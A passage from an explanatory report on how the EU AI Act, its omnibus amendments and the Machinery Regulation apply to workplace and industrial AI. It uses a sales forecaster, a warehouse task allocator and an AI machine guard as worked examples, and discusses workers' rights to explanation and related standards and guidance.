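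Trade unions objected, and they have a good argument. The list of requirements to be transferred includes the AI Act's technical requirements, such as transparency and human oversight, and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. But it omits Article 26, so an employer that installs an AI-controlled machine will not have the AI Act's duties to inform workers in advance, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs.

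Other laws partly fill this gap. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to consult workers about the health and safety consequences of new technology. The Machinery Regulation comes closer than Article 86 to requiring an explanation for the operator. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must communicate comprehensibly to operators what they are going to do and why.

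Still, avoiding duplication doesn't justify dropping Article 26, because it applies to employers, while the overlapping product requirements apply to manufacturers. Lawmakers could have spared manufacturers a duplicate assessment and kept employers' duty to tell workers about the system.

### Three systems under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply to a demand planner's forecast, software that assigns warehouse tasks and a camera that stops a robot when someone comes near. All three are assumed to be new products, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.

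| System | Likely status | Main duties | Right to an explanation of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast | Not high-risk | Support for staff's AI literacy | None |
| Task allocator that uses workers' past performance | High-risk under Annex III from 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Article 86, if the effect is significant; GDPR if solely automated |
| AI-controlled machine guard | Safety component of machinery | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | None under Article 86 |

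The sales forecast does not make decisions about people or protect anyone from injury. Its vendor and user must support their staff's understanding of AI, but according to the FPF timeline, the omnibus removed the earlier duty to ensure that this understanding was sufficient. No EU law requires the planner's screen to show "includes 200 for promotion", so her company has to ask the vendor for that line if it wants it.

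A forecast of equipment failure is harder to classify. At a water company, a model that detects dangerous wear in a pump could be a safety component of the water supply and so high-risk under Annex III. Annex III does not list petrochemical plants, so the same model would be high-risk there only if it were part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that required third-party assessment. Operators at the two sites could therefore receive the same warning but have different legal protection.

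Whether the warehouse allocator is high-risk depends partly on how it assigns jobs. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, says the employment category covers software that assigns tasks based on individual workers' behaviour or traits, or that monitors or evaluates their performance. Software that gives each job to the nearest free worker may fall outside the category if it does none of these things. If it also learns who walks fastest and gives that person more work, it is probably high-risk. This would not change if a dispatcher signed off on the assignments. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences how a company evaluates workers, even when a manager formally decides.

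A worker is not entitled to an explanation of every task just because the AI system is classed as high-risk. Handling one awkward parcel is unlikely to affect her significantly, but losing shifts or pay could. Article 13 would not give her a reason either, because the information it requires goes to her employer. She benefits only if the employer uses that information to check the software or passes it on to her.

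The machine guard has a safety function, but its status also depends on whether the law requires outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires it for safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. A guard that keeps learning fits this description, but it is less clear whether a model that engineers freeze before installation does. A manufacturer that avoided outside assessment would also avoid the extra AI requirements. In either case, the engineering standard IEC 61508 and the technical report TR 5469 may influence how the manufacturer tests the guard.

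### Standards and voluntary guidance

A standard could settle some of the questions that Article 13 leaves open for providers, such as how to document what an output means. The European standards bodies are drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. But according to the European Parliament overview, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. Until the transparency standard is ready, providers have to defend their own interpretation of "sufficiently transparent".

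ISO/IEC TS 6254, the 2025 international specification on explainability, describes methods for meeting different audiences' needs for explanation. A plant can use it to decide who needs an explanation and what kind, then write those requirements into its purchase contract. Following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because it is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

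In the United States, NIST's AI risk framework is voluntary. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. The note outlines planned guidance, so a utility cannot yet use it as a checklist for explaining AI decisions.

Joint guidance that CISA and eight other agencies issued in December 2025 lists lack of explainability among the risks of using AI in operational technology, such as industrial control systems. It also advises that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. The advice has no legal force, but a plant could adopt it as a purchasing rule. A language model might then summarise alarms or draft a maintenance order, while a separate system would decide whether to shut down a reactor.
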